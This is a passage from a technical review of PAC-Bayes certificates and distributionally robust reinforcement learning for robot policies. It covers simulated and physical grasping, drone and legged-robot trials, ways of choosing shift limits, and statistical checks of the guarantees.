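The grasping experiment by Majumdar and colleagues used a neural network and more realistic environments. A simulated robot arm had to lift an object more than 2 cm off a table. The network received a depth image and chose the grasp position and wrist angle. Its first layers came from an existing image-recognition network, and training adjusted only the last three. Training used 2,000 objects drawn at random from ShapeNet, a library of more than 50,000 3D models.

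The certificate guaranteed an average success rate of at least 70.6% on new objects from the same source. In a test on 1,000 such objects, the arm succeeded with 82.0% of them.

A little under half of this gap may come from the allowance for error in estimating the training cost, because Majumdar and colleagues drew only 1,000 networks from the policy posterior. If the average cost of these networks was 0.18, the same as in the test, this allowance raises the estimate to 0.23 before the PAC-Bayes theorem adds anything. Drawing 30,000 networks, as they did for the wheeled robot, would have raised the guaranteed success rate to about 75% without any new objects.

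A network trained without the PAC-Bayes penalty succeeded with 78.0% of the test objects. The difference of four percentage points is encouraging but weak evidence that the penalty helps, because it comes from only one training run of each kind.

### Planning from depth images

*Probably Approximately Correct Vision-Based Planning using Motion Primitives* (Veer and Majumdar, 2020) applied the same theory to harder control problems. A motion primitive is a short manoeuvre prepared in advance, such as a smooth swerve to the left. The policy takes a depth image as input and selects a primitive, so it doesn't have to learn low-level control of motors or rotors.

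In one simulation, a drone chose among 25 motion primitives to fly through a tunnel filled with randomly placed cylinders. In the other, a four-legged robot crossed uneven ground with slopes of up to 35 degrees. The robot's policy also received joint readings and chose its gait settings about once per step.

Veer and Majumdar trained the policy prior on one set of environments with evolutionary strategies, a method that tries random variations of a network's weights and moves towards the better ones. Training took about 22 hours for the drone. They then drew a finite number of networks from the prior and used a separate set of environments to adjust the networks' probabilities so as to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. They estimated the true costs from 5,000 further environments.

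| Environments for the bound | Drone: certificate | Drone: true cost | Four-legged robot: certificate | Four-legged robot: true cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.260 | 0.183 | 0.239 | 0.183 |
| 2,000 | 0.230 | 0.184 | 0.219 | 0.183 |
| 4,000 | 0.216 | 0.184 | 0.207 | 0.178 |

The certificates are fairly tight, but they don't bound the crash rate. The drone's cost is the fraction of the 12-second flight still left when it hits something, so a crash just before the end has a cost near zero. If every crash happened halfway through, a cost of 0.184 would mean that the drone crashed in 37% of its flights. The four-legged robot's cost is the fraction of a six-metre course that it fails to cover. A certificate of 0.207 guarantees that it covers at least 79% of the distance on average, but it may finish fewer than 79% of the courses.

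The drone's true cost didn't improve as the number of environments grew from 1,000 to 4,000. Nearly all the learning seems to have happened when the prior was trained, which supports Picard-Weibel and colleagues' criticism of trained priors. If the drone's training cost was close to its true cost, the KL penalty in the bound must be almost zero, which suggests the posterior had barely moved from the prior. A single policy with an average cost of 0.184 on the same 4,000 environments would have a held-out bound of 0.203, lower than the PAC-Bayes certificate of 0.216.

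Both certificates assume that disturbances in use are like those in training, and Veer and Majumdar gave unfamiliar gusts of wind as an example of a problem they had not solved. Gurgen, Majumdar and Veer (2021), in *Learning Provably Robust Motion Planners Using Funnel Libraries*, combined PAC-Bayes with a worst-case guarantee against disturbances. For each primitive, they computed a "funnel", a region that contains every path the robot could take under any disturbance in a permitted set. A planner that keeps the whole funnel clear of obstacles is safe for all of those disturbances, and the PAC-Bayes bound then covers new obstacle layouts. The guarantee still requires the layouts to come from the same distribution and the disturbances to stay within a limit, but each assumption now applies to the part of the environment where it is easier to defend.

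### Generating difficult environments

In *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning via Adversarial Environment Generation* (2021), Ren and Majumdar tried to prepare policies for environments outside the training set. Their method starts with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks. The first compresses an environment, such as an image or the shape of a mug, into a short list of numbers, and the second reconstructs the environment from the list. Each list is a point in a latent space. Moving a point slightly and reconstructing an environment from it might produce a mug with a narrower opening.

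The training examples become equally likely points in this space. A Wasserstein ball of radius ρ contains every distribution made by moving these points by at most ρ on average. With 200 training images, an adversary could move every point by ρ, or move one by 200ρ and leave the rest alone. Unlike a KL limit, the ball allows environments that never occurred in training.

Distance in the latent space has to reflect difficulty, or the adversary could use up its whole budget on repainting the mugs. Ren and Majumdar therefore train another network to predict the policy's cost from a point, and limit how fast the prediction can change with distance. If this limit is γ, then for every distribution in the ball,

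average predicted cost ≤ average predicted cost on the training set + γρ.

They aimed for a γ of 0.04, so a radius of 5 could raise the average predicted cost by at most 0.2.

The bound concerns predicted cost because the true cost satisfies no such limit. A slightly wider mug may no longer fit in the gripper, which raises the cost from 0 to 1. The simulator also gives no gradient to show the algorithm how to make environments harder. A smooth predictor solves both problems, but it can be wrong about the unfamiliar environments that matter. Ren and Majumdar also note that the limit on γ probably makes the predictions vary less than the true costs do, so the predictor could underestimate the cost in the worst environments.

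The algorithm moves points towards higher predicted cost, reconstructs the new environments, adds them to the training set and retrains the policy. It does this 30 times. To make the search practical, it replaces the fixed radius with a penalty on distance and stops moving a point once its predicted cost has risen by a chosen amount. No single ρ therefore applies to the finished policy, and the experiments measure performance but do not provide a certificate.

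In the first experiment, a policy had to swing up and balance a pendulum using images of a coloured landmark on a backdrop, taken by a camera attached to the pendulum. A reward of 1 matches the performance of a policy given the pendulum's true state. Compared with ordinary training, the method lowered the reward on familiar backdrops from 0.892 to 0.858, but raised it from 0.359 to 0.432 when the landmark was closer to the centre and from 0.669 to 0.740 when the landmark was larger.

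The new method's results depended heavily on how much difficulty it added. In a version with a handwritten 6 as the backdrop, Ren and Majumdar trained on one collection of digits and tested on another. Ordinary training earned 0.733. The new method earned 0.842 when the target rise in predicted cost was 20% of its range. At 40% and 50%, it prepared the policy for environments that were too hard and earned less than ordinary training (0.654 and 0.514).

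In the second experiment, Ren and Majumdar trained an arm to grasp 255 simulated objects. In one simulated test on 205 other objects, the success rate was 87.7% when training included generated objects and 74.8% when it did not. They then tested three policies from each method on a real Franka Panda arm with 40 household objects.

| Training method | Successful grasps out of 40, three policies |
|---|---|
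| Adversarially generated objects | 39, 39, 38 |
| Objects from an existing set of difficult shapes | 37, 36, 36 |
| Randomly assembled shapes | 36, 36, 36 |
| No added objects | 34, 34, 33 |

The ranking is consistent, but all the policies were tested on the same 40 objects, and every method failed on a wooden cube almost as wide as the gripper. Forty trials are also too few for a strong certificate. Even if the objects had been drawn at random from a known source, 39 successes would show only that the failure rate is at most 17.6%, with 99% confidence.

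### Training for altered dynamics

Other researchers kept the task the same and changed the physics. Abdullah, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *Wasserstein Robust Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy against the worst dynamics they could find within a set Wasserstein distance of a reference simulator. A limit of 1 cm would allow every predicted position to be wrong by 1 cm, or one in a hundred to be wrong by a metre.

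They first used a neural network to represent the altered dynamics, but this produced worst cases that were physically impossible. In a task where a cart balances a pole, for example, the pole's angle changed without any change in its angular velocity. They therefore let the adversary change only the simulator's physical parameters. These parameters stay the same throughout a run, so the adversary can't choose a different fault in each state, as it could with a rectangular uncertainty set.

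Abdullah and colleagues report large gains over standard and robust methods in MuJoCo tasks. They also criticise earlier experiments for comparing robust methods mainly with standard ones, which are easy to beat because they weren't designed for altered dynamics. When they compared robust methods with one another, a method from 2017 beat some newer ones.

The adversary searches for bad dynamics by making small adjustments, so it can miss the worst case, and the lowest return it finds may be higher than the true minimum. These tests therefore don't certify a policy's worst-case return. A certificate must give a value that is no higher than the true minimum, as the interval calculations in Carol do. The generated environments of Ren and Majumdar can also miss the worst case, so they don't provide a certificate either.

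Training under the expected test conditions isn't always best. In *The Indoor-Training Effect*, Bono, Madan and colleagues (2025) added controlled amounts of noise to the transitions of Atari games. They found cases in which agents trained without noise did better in the noisy game than agents trained in it. This doesn't contradict the shift bounds, because they limit how much worse one fixed policy can do when its environment changes, and don't compare it with a policy trained elsewhere. A learner may find good behaviour more easily without noise, and that advantage can outweigh the loss from the shift.

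*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) also adds robustness, but after training, by leaving the policy unchanged and running a planner alongside it at deployment. At each step, the planner simulates possible futures in a learned model of the environment. It shifts every predicted state, within a set radius, towards states with lower value under the policy, then picks the action that does best in these pessimistic futures.

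The planner's tests used two MuJoCo tasks, one varying the damping and gearing of a simulated arm and the other varying the torso mass and friction of a hopping robot. In every test, performance fell less with the planner than without it. For the arm, planning without the pessimistic shifts provided much of the benefit. The planner also had to stop simulating when several learned models' predictions of the next state diverged. In one test without this precaution, it did worse than the original policy, apparently because it exploited errors in the model.

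Herremans and colleagues acknowledge that the method has no formal guarantee. The planner's adversary looks for states with a low value under the *original* dynamics, because the robust values are unknown. With a one-step horizon, the calculation is a single application of the robust Bellman equation. Longer horizons worked better in the tests, but this equivalence no longer holds for them.

For the hopping robot with an altered torso mass, performance improved as the radius grew, stayed high between 0.045 and 0.075, and was lower at a radius of 0.12. The radius limits errors in the predicted state, and the method provides no way to convert between those errors and a change in mass. Herremans and colleagues could identify the useful range because they could change the mass in a simulator and measure the result.

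## Trials on physical robots

A certificate computed in a simulator doesn't formally cover a physical robot, because moving to the real world changes the environment by an unknown amount. An environment includes the dynamics, so even an exact physical copy of a simulated room is a different environment. If the simulator never produces the robot's real dynamics, the KL divergence between the real and simulated environment distributions is infinite and the total variation is 1, so bounds based on either give no guarantee.

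Comparing outcomes instead of environments gives a more useful rule. Suppose the physical rooms have the same distribution of layouts as the simulated ones. Let η be the probability that the robot fails in a physical room but succeeds in its simulated copy. Every physical failure either matches a simulated failure or is one of these disagreements, so

real failure rate ≤ simulated failure rate + η.

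If η is 5%, a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% in simulation becomes 83.6% on the robot. Simulated runs provide no information about η, so the user has to assume an upper limit on it or run physical trials.

In each trial below, researchers computed a certificate in simulation, then ran the policy on a robot without further training. The results show how well the simulator matched reality.

### An obstacle-avoiding drone

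Majumdar and colleagues tested their method on the Parrot Swing, a 75-gram drone that can hover or fly like a plane. They measured how it responded to steering commands and fitted a simple simulation to the results. They then trained a distribution over 100 steering rules on 1,000 simulated environments and obtained a guaranteed success rate of 88.6% at 99% confidence.

The physical drone flew at 2 metres per second in a netted area of 7 by 18 metres. To succeed, it had to avoid large cylinders for five seconds and land safely. It succeeded in 18 of 20 flights.

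The Swing has no obstacle sensor, so a motion-capture system tracked the drone and the cylinders, and a computer used their positions to calculate what a 40-ray depth sensor would have measured. The trial therefore tested the simulated flight dynamics but not the errors of a real depth sensor.

For 18 successes in 20 independent flights, the exact 95% confidence interval for the drone's true success rate runs from 68% to 99%. If the true rate were at the lower end, the drone would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding 18 or more times. If it were at the upper end, the drone would have a 2.5% chance of succeeding 18 or fewer times.

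This result is enough to rule out a complete failure of the simulation, since a drone that crashed on half its flights would do this well in only about one in 5,000 such trials. But a drone with a true success rate of 75%, well below the guarantee, would do this well 9% of the time. Confirming the guaranteed success rate of 88.6% at 99% confidence would take 39 flights without a failure, or nearly 3,000 flights if one in ten failed.

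### Grasping mugs and pushing boxes

*Generalization Guarantees for Imitation Learning* (Ren, Veer and Majumdar, 2020) uses human demonstrations to build the policy prior. A person controlled a simulated robot arm, and a neural network learned to reproduce the movements. The network takes five or ten extra numbers as input, and different values produce different movements, such as grasping a mug at different points on its rim. The prior is a Gaussian distribution over these numbers.

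The second stage of training freezes the network and adjusts only the distribution of the extra numbers, so the PAC-Bayes penalty stays small. The values that Ren and colleagues list for one mug-grasping posterior give a KL divergence of about 3.7, roughly the same as for picking one steering rule out of 50.

For mugs, the guaranteed success rate from 500 simulated environments was 93.0%, and the arm succeeded in 98.4% of new simulated environments. Ren and colleagues then tested a real Franka Panda arm on 25 mugs in three rounds, with different starting positions and policies each time. It succeeded with all 25 mugs in the first two rounds and with 24 in the third, where it failed on a mug with a base wider than its rim.

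The 93.0% guarantee has a weakness even in simulation, because the 500 training mugs were rescaled copies of fewer than 50 original shapes and so weren't independent draws from mugs in general. If each original shape counted as one environment, the guarantee could be at most about 86%, even if every training grasp had succeeded. The good results on different shapes are encouraging, but they don't follow from the guarantee.

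In the second task, the arm pushed boxes into a target region, using a depth camera to correct its movements. With 1,000 simulated environments, the guarantee was 88.8% for an easy version and 79.1% for a hard one. Ren and colleagues ran three physical tests of each version with 15 blocks. The success rates were 80.0%, 86.7% and 93.3% for the easy version and 80.0% in all three tests of the hard version.

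Two of the easy tests fell below the guarantee, and Ren and colleagues suspect that imperfect depth images and small differences in dynamics were the cause. They may be right, but an arm with a true success rate of 88.8% would still succeed on 12 or fewer of 15 blocks 23% of the time. Comparing a success rate with the guarantee also slightly understates the robot's performance. The guarantee uses a cost that depends on how far the box ends up from the target, so a near miss has a cost below 1 but counts as a complete failure in the success rate.

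### A four-legged robot indoors

In *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real*, Hsu, Ren and colleagues trained a four-legged robot to cross furnished rooms using a colour camera. In an arrangement they call shielding, one policy steers the robot toward the target, and a backup policy takes over when a learned safety estimate predicts that the robot would get too close to an obstacle.

Training had two stages, both in simulation. The first used 500 rooms with randomly arranged furniture to produce the policy prior. The second, which Hsu and colleagues call "Lab", used 1,000 rooms with realistic layouts to produce the posterior and the certificate.

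The certificate guaranteed that the robot would reach its target without a collision in at least 70.1% of new rooms, and would avoid collisions in at least 70.8%. Without shielding, the guarantees were 29.7% and 30.4%. Hsu and colleagues then chose ten locations in a university building that resembled the simulated rooms and ran the robot three times in each. It reached the target in 23 of 30 runs and avoided collisions in 26.

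All three unfinished runs happened in the same room, where the backup policy kept steering the robot away from the centre. The robot reached the target in that room when the safety margin was smaller. Runs in the same room are far from independent, so the trial has closer to 10 independent data points than 30.

The next table gives the results of all three sets of trials. The 95% intervals treat every run as independent, so they are probably too narrow for trials that reused objects or rooms.

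| Physical task | Simulated environments for the certificate | Guaranteed success | Success in new simulated environments | Physical successes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone flight | 1,000 | 88.6% | not reported | 18 of 20 | 68.3–98.8% |
| Grasping mugs | 500 | 93.0% | 98.4% | 74 of 75 | 92.8–100.0% |
| Pushing boxes, easy | 1,000 | 88.8% | 93.7% | 39 of 45 | 73.2–94.9% |
| Pushing boxes, hard | 1,000 | 79.1% | 86.4% | 36 of 45 | 65.4–90.4% |
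| Four-legged robot, reaching target | 1,000 | 70.1% | 78.6% | 23 of 30 | 57.7–90.1% |
| Four-legged robot, avoiding collisions | 1,000 | 70.8% | 79.4% | 26 of 30 | 69.3–96.2% |

Every interval contains the guaranteed rate, so none of these trials can show whether the guarantee held on the physical robot. Every interval also contains the simulated success rate, where there is one, so the robots may have performed as well as in simulation or noticeably worse.

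Hsu and colleagues state that their guarantee assumes no shift between the Lab and real environments. They also write that earlier hardware trials consistently validated such bounds, citing Ren and colleagues among others. That claim is too strong, because two of the easy pushing tests fell below the bound and the other trials were too small to confirm their bounds.

### Certifying on real environments

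A user can avoid the shift from simulator to robot by measuring every cost on the robot, with rooms or objects drawn from the same distribution as those it will face in use.

The main obstacle is the number of runs, because computing a PAC-Bayes bound requires running many policies in each environment. For the mug certificate, Ren and colleagues ran 10,000 sampled policies in each of 500 environments, a total of five million simulated grasps. At 30 seconds per grasp, a physical arm would take nearly five years to do the same. Testing one finished policy on 500 held-out mugs would take about four hours.

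The next table shows how many real environments a held-out test needs at 99% confidence, with one run in each.

| Guaranteed success rate | Environments needed with no failures | Environments needed if failures occur at half the permitted rate |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 44 | about 280 |
| 95% | 90 | about 580 |
| 99% | 459 | about 3,000 |

Even if the four-legged robot had succeeded every time in ten randomly chosen locations, the guarantee at 99% confidence would have been only 63%.

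Hsu and colleagues estimate that their method needs at least a few hundred Lab environments to bring the guarantee within ten percentage points of actual performance. They consider this difficult for university laboratories but realistic for companies with large test facilities, warehouses or fleets of test cars.

### A policy prior from generated environments

Agarwal, Veer and colleagues (2021), in *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning*, tried to reduce the number of real environments needed. They use a generative model, a program that produces artificial environments, to build the policy prior, and keep all the real data for the bound:

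1. The generative model produces 50 datasets of 50 environments each.
2. A training algorithm produces one policy from each dataset, and the prior gives these 50 policies equal probability.
3. Each policy runs in every real environment, and the user adjusts the policies' probabilities to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound.

Unrealistic generated environments can weaken the guarantee but not invalidate it, because they affect only the prior. With 500 real mugs, step 3 would take 25,000 grasps, or about nine days at 30 seconds per grasp.

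However, Agarwal and colleagues didn't run this step on hardware. The "real-world" environments in their experiments were simulated, using computer models of mugs and randomly generated obstacle courses. The experiments show how much a generator can reduce the number of environments needed, but the certificates still don't cover the shift to a physical robot.

In the drone experiment, the "real" courses had 23 obstacles, and the generator produced courses with 10 to 30. Courses with 30 obstacles gave the best results, so practising on courses harder than the real ones seems to have helped. With 980 real environments, the certificate was 0.209, compared with 0.298 for Veer and Majumdar's earlier method, which splits the real data to train its prior. The earlier method needed 4,480 environments to reach 0.215, so the generator reduced the number needed by more than three quarters.

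This was a favourable test, because the generator drew the obstacles' sizes and positions from the same distributions as the real courses. Agarwal and colleagues also describe their best certificate, 0.168, as guaranteeing success in 83% of environments. This is incorrect because, as in Veer and Majumdar's drone experiment, the cost function assigns a late crash a value much less than 1.

For grasping, the generator produced hollow cylinders as crude substitutes for mugs. With the same 500 mugs that Ren and colleagues used, the guaranteed success rate rose from 93.0% to 94.6%. A physical arm then succeeded in 29 of 30 grasps on ten mugs. Even if the grasps were independent, the 95% interval would run from 82.8% to 99.9%, which is too wide to confirm a success rate of at least 94.6%, although Agarwal and colleagues say the result validates the bound.

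A generator also makes a simple held-out test more attractive. If the user trains one policy entirely on cylinders, all 500 mugs are available for testing. If that policy failed on 2% of them, its guaranteed success rate would be 95.5% at 99% confidence. This is higher than the PAC-Bayes result and would take only 500 grasps. The PAC-Bayes method is more useful when the generator is poor and the user needs real data to find out which of the 50 policies work.

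### Getting more from each physical trial

Researchers also use physical trials to compare policies, which usually takes even more runs. Hsu and colleagues tested two alternatives in the same ten locations. A PAC-Bayes policy without shielding succeeded in 13 of 30 runs, and a safety method without a certificate succeeded in 20.

If the runs were independent, two equally good policies would show a gap as large as 23 versus 13 successes only about 2% of the time. The gap between 23 and 20 is very weak evidence of a real difference. An experimenter would need about 310 independent runs of each policy to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

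The experimenter also has to fix the number of runs in advance or use a statistical method designed for repeated checks. Stopping as soon as one policy is ahead makes a lucky streak look like a real difference and invalidates the ordinary confidence interval.

Simulation can reduce the number of physical runs without the user assuming that the simulator is accurate. The user runs the policy in some physical rooms and in simulated copies of the same rooms, then subtracts the simulated success rate from the physical one. Adding this difference to the success rate across many simulated rooms gives an estimate of the physical robot's success rate. This corrects for the simulator's errors as long as the physical rooms are a random sample of the rooms that the simulator copies.

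Suppose the robot succeeds 80% of the time in both physical and simulated runs, and the two outcomes disagree in 5% of rooms, equally often in each direction. Combining 100 physical runs with the simulated results gives a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of 2.2 percentage points, compared with 4.0 for the physical runs alone. Matching this without the simulator would take about 320 physical runs.

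The advantage disappears when outcomes disagree in 16% of rooms. Above that rate, the simple correction is worse than ignoring the simulator. The method also requires simulated copies of many real rooms, so it saves effort only if scanning a room takes less work than running the robot there.

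## Choosing the shift limit and checking it after deployment

The shift limit can't be determined from training data alone, because those data don't depend on the test environments. Users instead take the limit from a known generator of environments, engineering tolerances, a statistical confidence set, tuning, or data collected in the target environment. Some of these methods give a limit that has little to do with how the environment will change.

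### Known generators and engineering tolerances

A user who controls the source of environments can calculate the shift limit. Suppose a warehouse robot was trained on a stream of objects in which 20% were bottles, and the managers promise to keep that share between 10% and 40%. The KL divergence from the training mix is 0.037 nats at 10% and 0.105 nats at 40%, so a limit of 0.105 covers every mix in between. With an ordinary certificate of 0.07, the chained KL bound guarantees a test cost of at most 0.21.

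The managers' control over the mix justifies this limit, as long as the bottles themselves stay the same. If the user knew the new mix exactly, they would not need a limit, because a held-out test using that mix would give a better guarantee. Even with an uncertain mix, separate certificates for bottles and other objects would usually work better, since the user could average the two using the proportions of the worst mix the managers allow.

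Engineering tolerances come from measurements and specifications, such as the friction of a sample of floors or the speed range on a motor's data sheet. They are justified as long as the parts stay within specification, which an engineer can check much more easily than a limit on divergence in nats. However, robust Markov decision processes need a radius expressed in probabilities, and converting tolerances into one can make the guarantee very conservative.

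For example, suppose the wheeled robot's motor may run 1% fast. At 2.5 metres per second and 20 steps per second, the robot then travels 1.25 mm too far at each step. If the nominal model includes position noise with a standard deviation of 1 cm, this error produces a total variation distance of 0.05 per step. With a discount factor of 0.99, the earlier coupling bound guarantees only 16.8% of the maximum return for a robot that earns the maximum in the nominal model.

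The guarantee is so weak because the adversary can use the radius for any change, including crashes, when only the speed is uncertain. Abdullah and colleagues avoided this problem by letting their adversary change only the simulator's physical parameters. But the resulting set isn't rectangular, so the robust Bellman equation no longer gives its exact worst case.

### Confidence sets

A confidence set gets its radius from the amount of data. *Cross-Domain Offline Policy Adaptation via Selective Transition Correction* (2026) gives a simple formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimated transition probability is within

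√(ln(2K/δ) / (2n))

of the true one, where K is the number of transition probabilities and n is the number of observations. The paper defines n as the size of the whole dataset, but strictly it should be the number of observations of each state–action pair.

Suppose a robot has two states, gripping and slipping, and two speeds, so K is 8. At high speed, it starts to slip in 2% of steps on the dry training floor and would start to slip in 10% on a wet floor. The next table shows the 95% confidence set if the observed frequency on the dry floor is exactly 2%.

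| Observations of each state and speed | Radius | Highest slip probability in the set | Does the set include the wet floor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.170 | 19.0% | Yes |
| 1,000 | 0.054 | 7.4% | No |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 3.7% | No |
| 100,000 | 0.005 | 2.5% | No |

The first set includes the wet floor only because 100 observations give such a poor estimate. With more data from the dry floor, the estimate improves and the set no longer includes the wet floor, so a robust policy trained on the larger dataset is less protected against water.

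The set is justified only if all the data come from the same fixed dynamics. Grand-Clément assumes this in the result on robust returns from estimated sets. To cover the wet floor as well, the user has to add an assumed change of 0.08 to the radius, and more dry-floor data cannot reduce this addition. The same problem arises in supervised learning. *Generalization Bounds with Minimal Dependency on Hypothesis Class via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) extends its bounds to shifted distributions and identifies the size of the set as the key choice when training and test data differ.

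### Tuning the radius

Another approach is to train policies at several radii, test them in altered validation environments and keep the best one. This is justified if the changes in deployment resemble those in validation. But the chosen radius is only a training setting, so although it may produce a good policy, it gives no reason to believe that the real dynamics lie inside the uncertainty set.

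A poorly chosen radius can hurt performance. In *Distributionally Robust Self Paced Curriculum Reinforcement Learning*, Satheesh, Powell and Aggarwal (2025) compared three ways of training on MuJoCo tasks with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm: with no robustness, with a large fixed KL radius, and with a radius that grew gradually during training. At the start of each test run, they rescaled every physical parameter at random by up to a set percentage. The next table gives the average returns.

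| Task | Change in physics | No robustness | Large fixed radius | Gradually enlarged radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | up to 10% | 1,468 | 1,517 | 2,339 |
| HalfCheetah | up to 50% | 386 | 478 | 935 |
| Hopper | up to 10% | 1,083 | 529 | 1,280 |
| Hopper | up to 50% | 416 | 267 | 474 |
| Walker2d | up to 10% | 1,625 | 477 | 2,015 |
| Walker2d | up to 50% | 611 | 293 | 636 |

On Hopper and Walker2d, a radius that was too large reduced both performance under normal conditions and safety under large changes, though one might expect it to improve safety. Satheesh and colleagues explain that a large radius makes the estimated values so pessimistic that the policy has trouble learning. They deliberately set the fixed radius high to show this effect, so the experiment doesn't show that a moderate fixed radius would fail.

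Their own method starts with a small radius and adjusts it after each round of training by an amount proportional to

2α × (target radius − current radius) − β × γ/(1 − γ).

The first term pulls the radius towards a target the user chooses, with a strength set by α. In the second term, β measures how quickly the worst-case value of a single step falls as the radius grows. When the policy performs poorly, β is large and the radius grows more slowly or shrinks.

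Satheesh and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.1% over the alternatives. Part of this may come from easier learning instead of greater robustness. On Walker2d, the gain over ordinary training was 24% when the physics changed by up to 10%, but only 4% when it changed by up to 50%. With five training runs per method, a difference of 4% could easily be due to chance.

The user must still choose a target radius, and the method may train the policy for a smaller one, however carefully the target was justified. The two terms balance when the radius is βγ/[2α(1 − γ)] below the target, which is 99β/(2α) at a discount factor of 0.99. Satheesh and colleagues include this gap in their convergence theorem. They also acknowledge that the radius has no direct link to the meaningful features of a task, so neither the target nor the gap is easy to interpret.

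The choice is harder still when several policies interact. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2026), in *Interactive Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Learning with General Function Approximation*, study games in which every agent has its own radius. They point out that a small change affecting one agent can lead the others to change their behaviour, which magnifies the original change. In their experiments with total variation sets, robust training held up much better under altered transitions than the non-robust version of the same method. They also note that an earlier algorithm for such games works only if the radius is below a threshold that shrinks as runs get longer. For long runs, the radius that the application needs could therefore be too large for that algorithm.

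### Changes that nobody can specify

All of these methods assume that the user has some idea of what might change. In *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Shifting Dynamics During Deployment*, a 2021 workshop paper, Stanton, Fakoor and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic. Researchers often test a policy against the same kind of disturbance they trained it on, but in most real deployments nobody can describe the changes accurately beforehand. Stanton and colleagues wanted a policy that tolerates changes in friction or body mass without simulating them in training.

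The method adds an adversary to Soft Actor-Critic. After each simulated step, the adversary shifts the next state slightly, in a direction meant to lower the policy's estimated return. The shift is a linear function of the state and action, with length at most ε. Training uses two adversaries and picks one at random for each run, so that the policy and a single adversary don't keep cycling through the same responses to each other.

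With ε at about 0.0067 (in rescaled units of the state), the policies for Hopper, Walker2d and Ant earned higher returns than ordinary ones over a wider range of masses and frictions, with little loss on the original task. The HalfCheetah and Humanoid policies showed no such improvement. The linear adversary also did better than one that followed the gradient of the critic's estimates. Stanton and colleagues suspect that the gradient often points to states where the critic is wrong rather than to states that are actually dangerous.

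The advantage of this approach is that the user doesn't have to name the change, but they still have to choose a limit, ε. Stanton and colleagues say the main difficulty was finding one value of ε that suits every task and every change. They suggest using the largest ε that doesn't noticeably reduce the return on the original task, since the user can observe any such reduction during training.

That rule is practical, but it sets the limit by how much performance is lost in making the policy robust, not by how much the environment will change. On HalfCheetah and Humanoid, it leads to policies much like those from ordinary training, so a user who followed it would get almost no extra protection, however slippery the floor became.

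The results don't amount to a worst-case guarantee either. If training solved the game against the adversary exactly, the policy's worst-case return would hold for every change the adversary could produce. But no formula converts a halved friction coefficient into a value of ε, so the user can't tell whether that change is covered. The tests also summarise performance by the area under the curve of return against mass or friction, which is effectively an average. Stanton and colleagues chose this score because the minimum over a wide range can be equally bad for every method.

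### Estimating the shift from target data

The best-justified shift limits come from data collected where the policy will be deployed. If the user can measure the policy's performance there, a held-out test makes a limit unnecessary. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives a held-out test bound for language models trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. The user tests the finished model on fresh prompts from the target distribution, and quadrupling the number of prompts halves the bound's margin.

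Target data can also re-centre a confidence set. With 10,000 observations of each state and speed on the wet floor, the slipping robot's set would run from 8.3% to 11.7% and remain valid until the floor changes again.

Often the user has only unlabelled data, such as photographs of the rooms but no runs in them. One way to use such data is to calculate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), another distance between distributions. The user first chooses a kernel, a function that scores how similar two inputs are. The kernel determines a class of functions and a norm that measures how large and uneven each function is. The MMD is the largest difference between a function's averages under the two distributions, over all functions in the class with norm at most 1.

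Ariq, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Whether to Adapt*, combine the MMD with PAC-Bayes for supervised learning. Their basic bound is

target error ≤ ordinary certificate + G × MMD + 2a + v.

Here G is the norm of a function that approximates the expected error for each input, and a is the largest error in that approximation. The last term, v, is the average change in the expected error for a given input, for example because the correct labels have changed.

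The same formula applies to a robot that works in carpeted and bare rooms. The kernel is 1 for two rooms of the same type and 0 otherwise. If the share of carpeted rooms rises from 20% to 40%, the MMD is √(0.2² + 0.2²), or 0.283. If the robot crashes in 20% of carpeted rooms and 5% of bare ones, G is 0.106 and a is zero. G times the MMD is 0.03, which equals the rise in the crash rate from 8% to 11%.

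In practice, the user has to estimate the MMD from photographs and allow for sampling error. With 10,000 photographs from each source, the allowance at 95% confidence is 0.074, which raises the shift term from 0.030 to 0.038. With 1,000 from each, the shift term is 0.055. These figures assume G is known, and Ariq and colleagues warn that a good fit to the training sample doesn't establish G or a.

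Ariq and colleagues use a version of the earlier two-worlds argument to prove that unlabelled data also give no information about v. For example, photographs can show that more rooms have carpets, but not that the carpets have become harder to drive on. The user can therefore estimate one part of the shift but still has to assume a limit on v or collect some outcomes from the target.

An earlier version of the work, *MMD-Balls as Credal Sets*, gave bounds on a model's error under a shift. The revised paper focuses on whether a proposed update will do better on the target than the existing model. In one artificial test, the update raised the error rate by 57.6 percentage points on the original distribution but lowered it by the same amount on the target. A certificate that used only the size of the MMD never accepted the update, while one that also used the shift's direction accepted it in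 all 1,000 repetitions. Direction matters because a large shift towards inputs that a model handles well is harmless.

On Covertype, a forest dataset, the certificate rejected every update. Some of these updates would have raised the error rate, by up to 2.75 percentage points, but a direct test with 10,000 target labels showed that others would have brought small improvements. For neural networks that classify images, the bound was vacuous, and Ariq and colleagues state that this experiment didn't satisfy the theorem's conditions. Breitholtz and Johansson had already combined the MMD with PAC-Bayes, and their bound was one of the four that were vacuous with ordinary priors.

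Estimated density ratios have the same weakness. *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift* (2026) certifies a reweighted training error, which equals the target error only if the ratios are accurate and the relation between inputs and labels hasn't changed. In a simulation that used the correct ratios, the bound held in all 100 repetitions. This is good evidence for the statistical method, but it doesn't test the assumption about labels.

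### Monitoring costs after deployment

A user can also check a certificate after deploying the robot. If the robot fails much more often than its certificate allows, the environments have probably changed. Farid, Veer and Majumdar turned this idea into a formal test in *Task-Driven Out-of-Distribution Detection with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning*.

They first compute a PAC-Bayes certificate for the single policy that the robot will use, which fails with probability at most δ. The robot then runs in n new environments and records its average cost. The user calculates

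average cost − certificate − √(ln(1/δ′)/(2n)).

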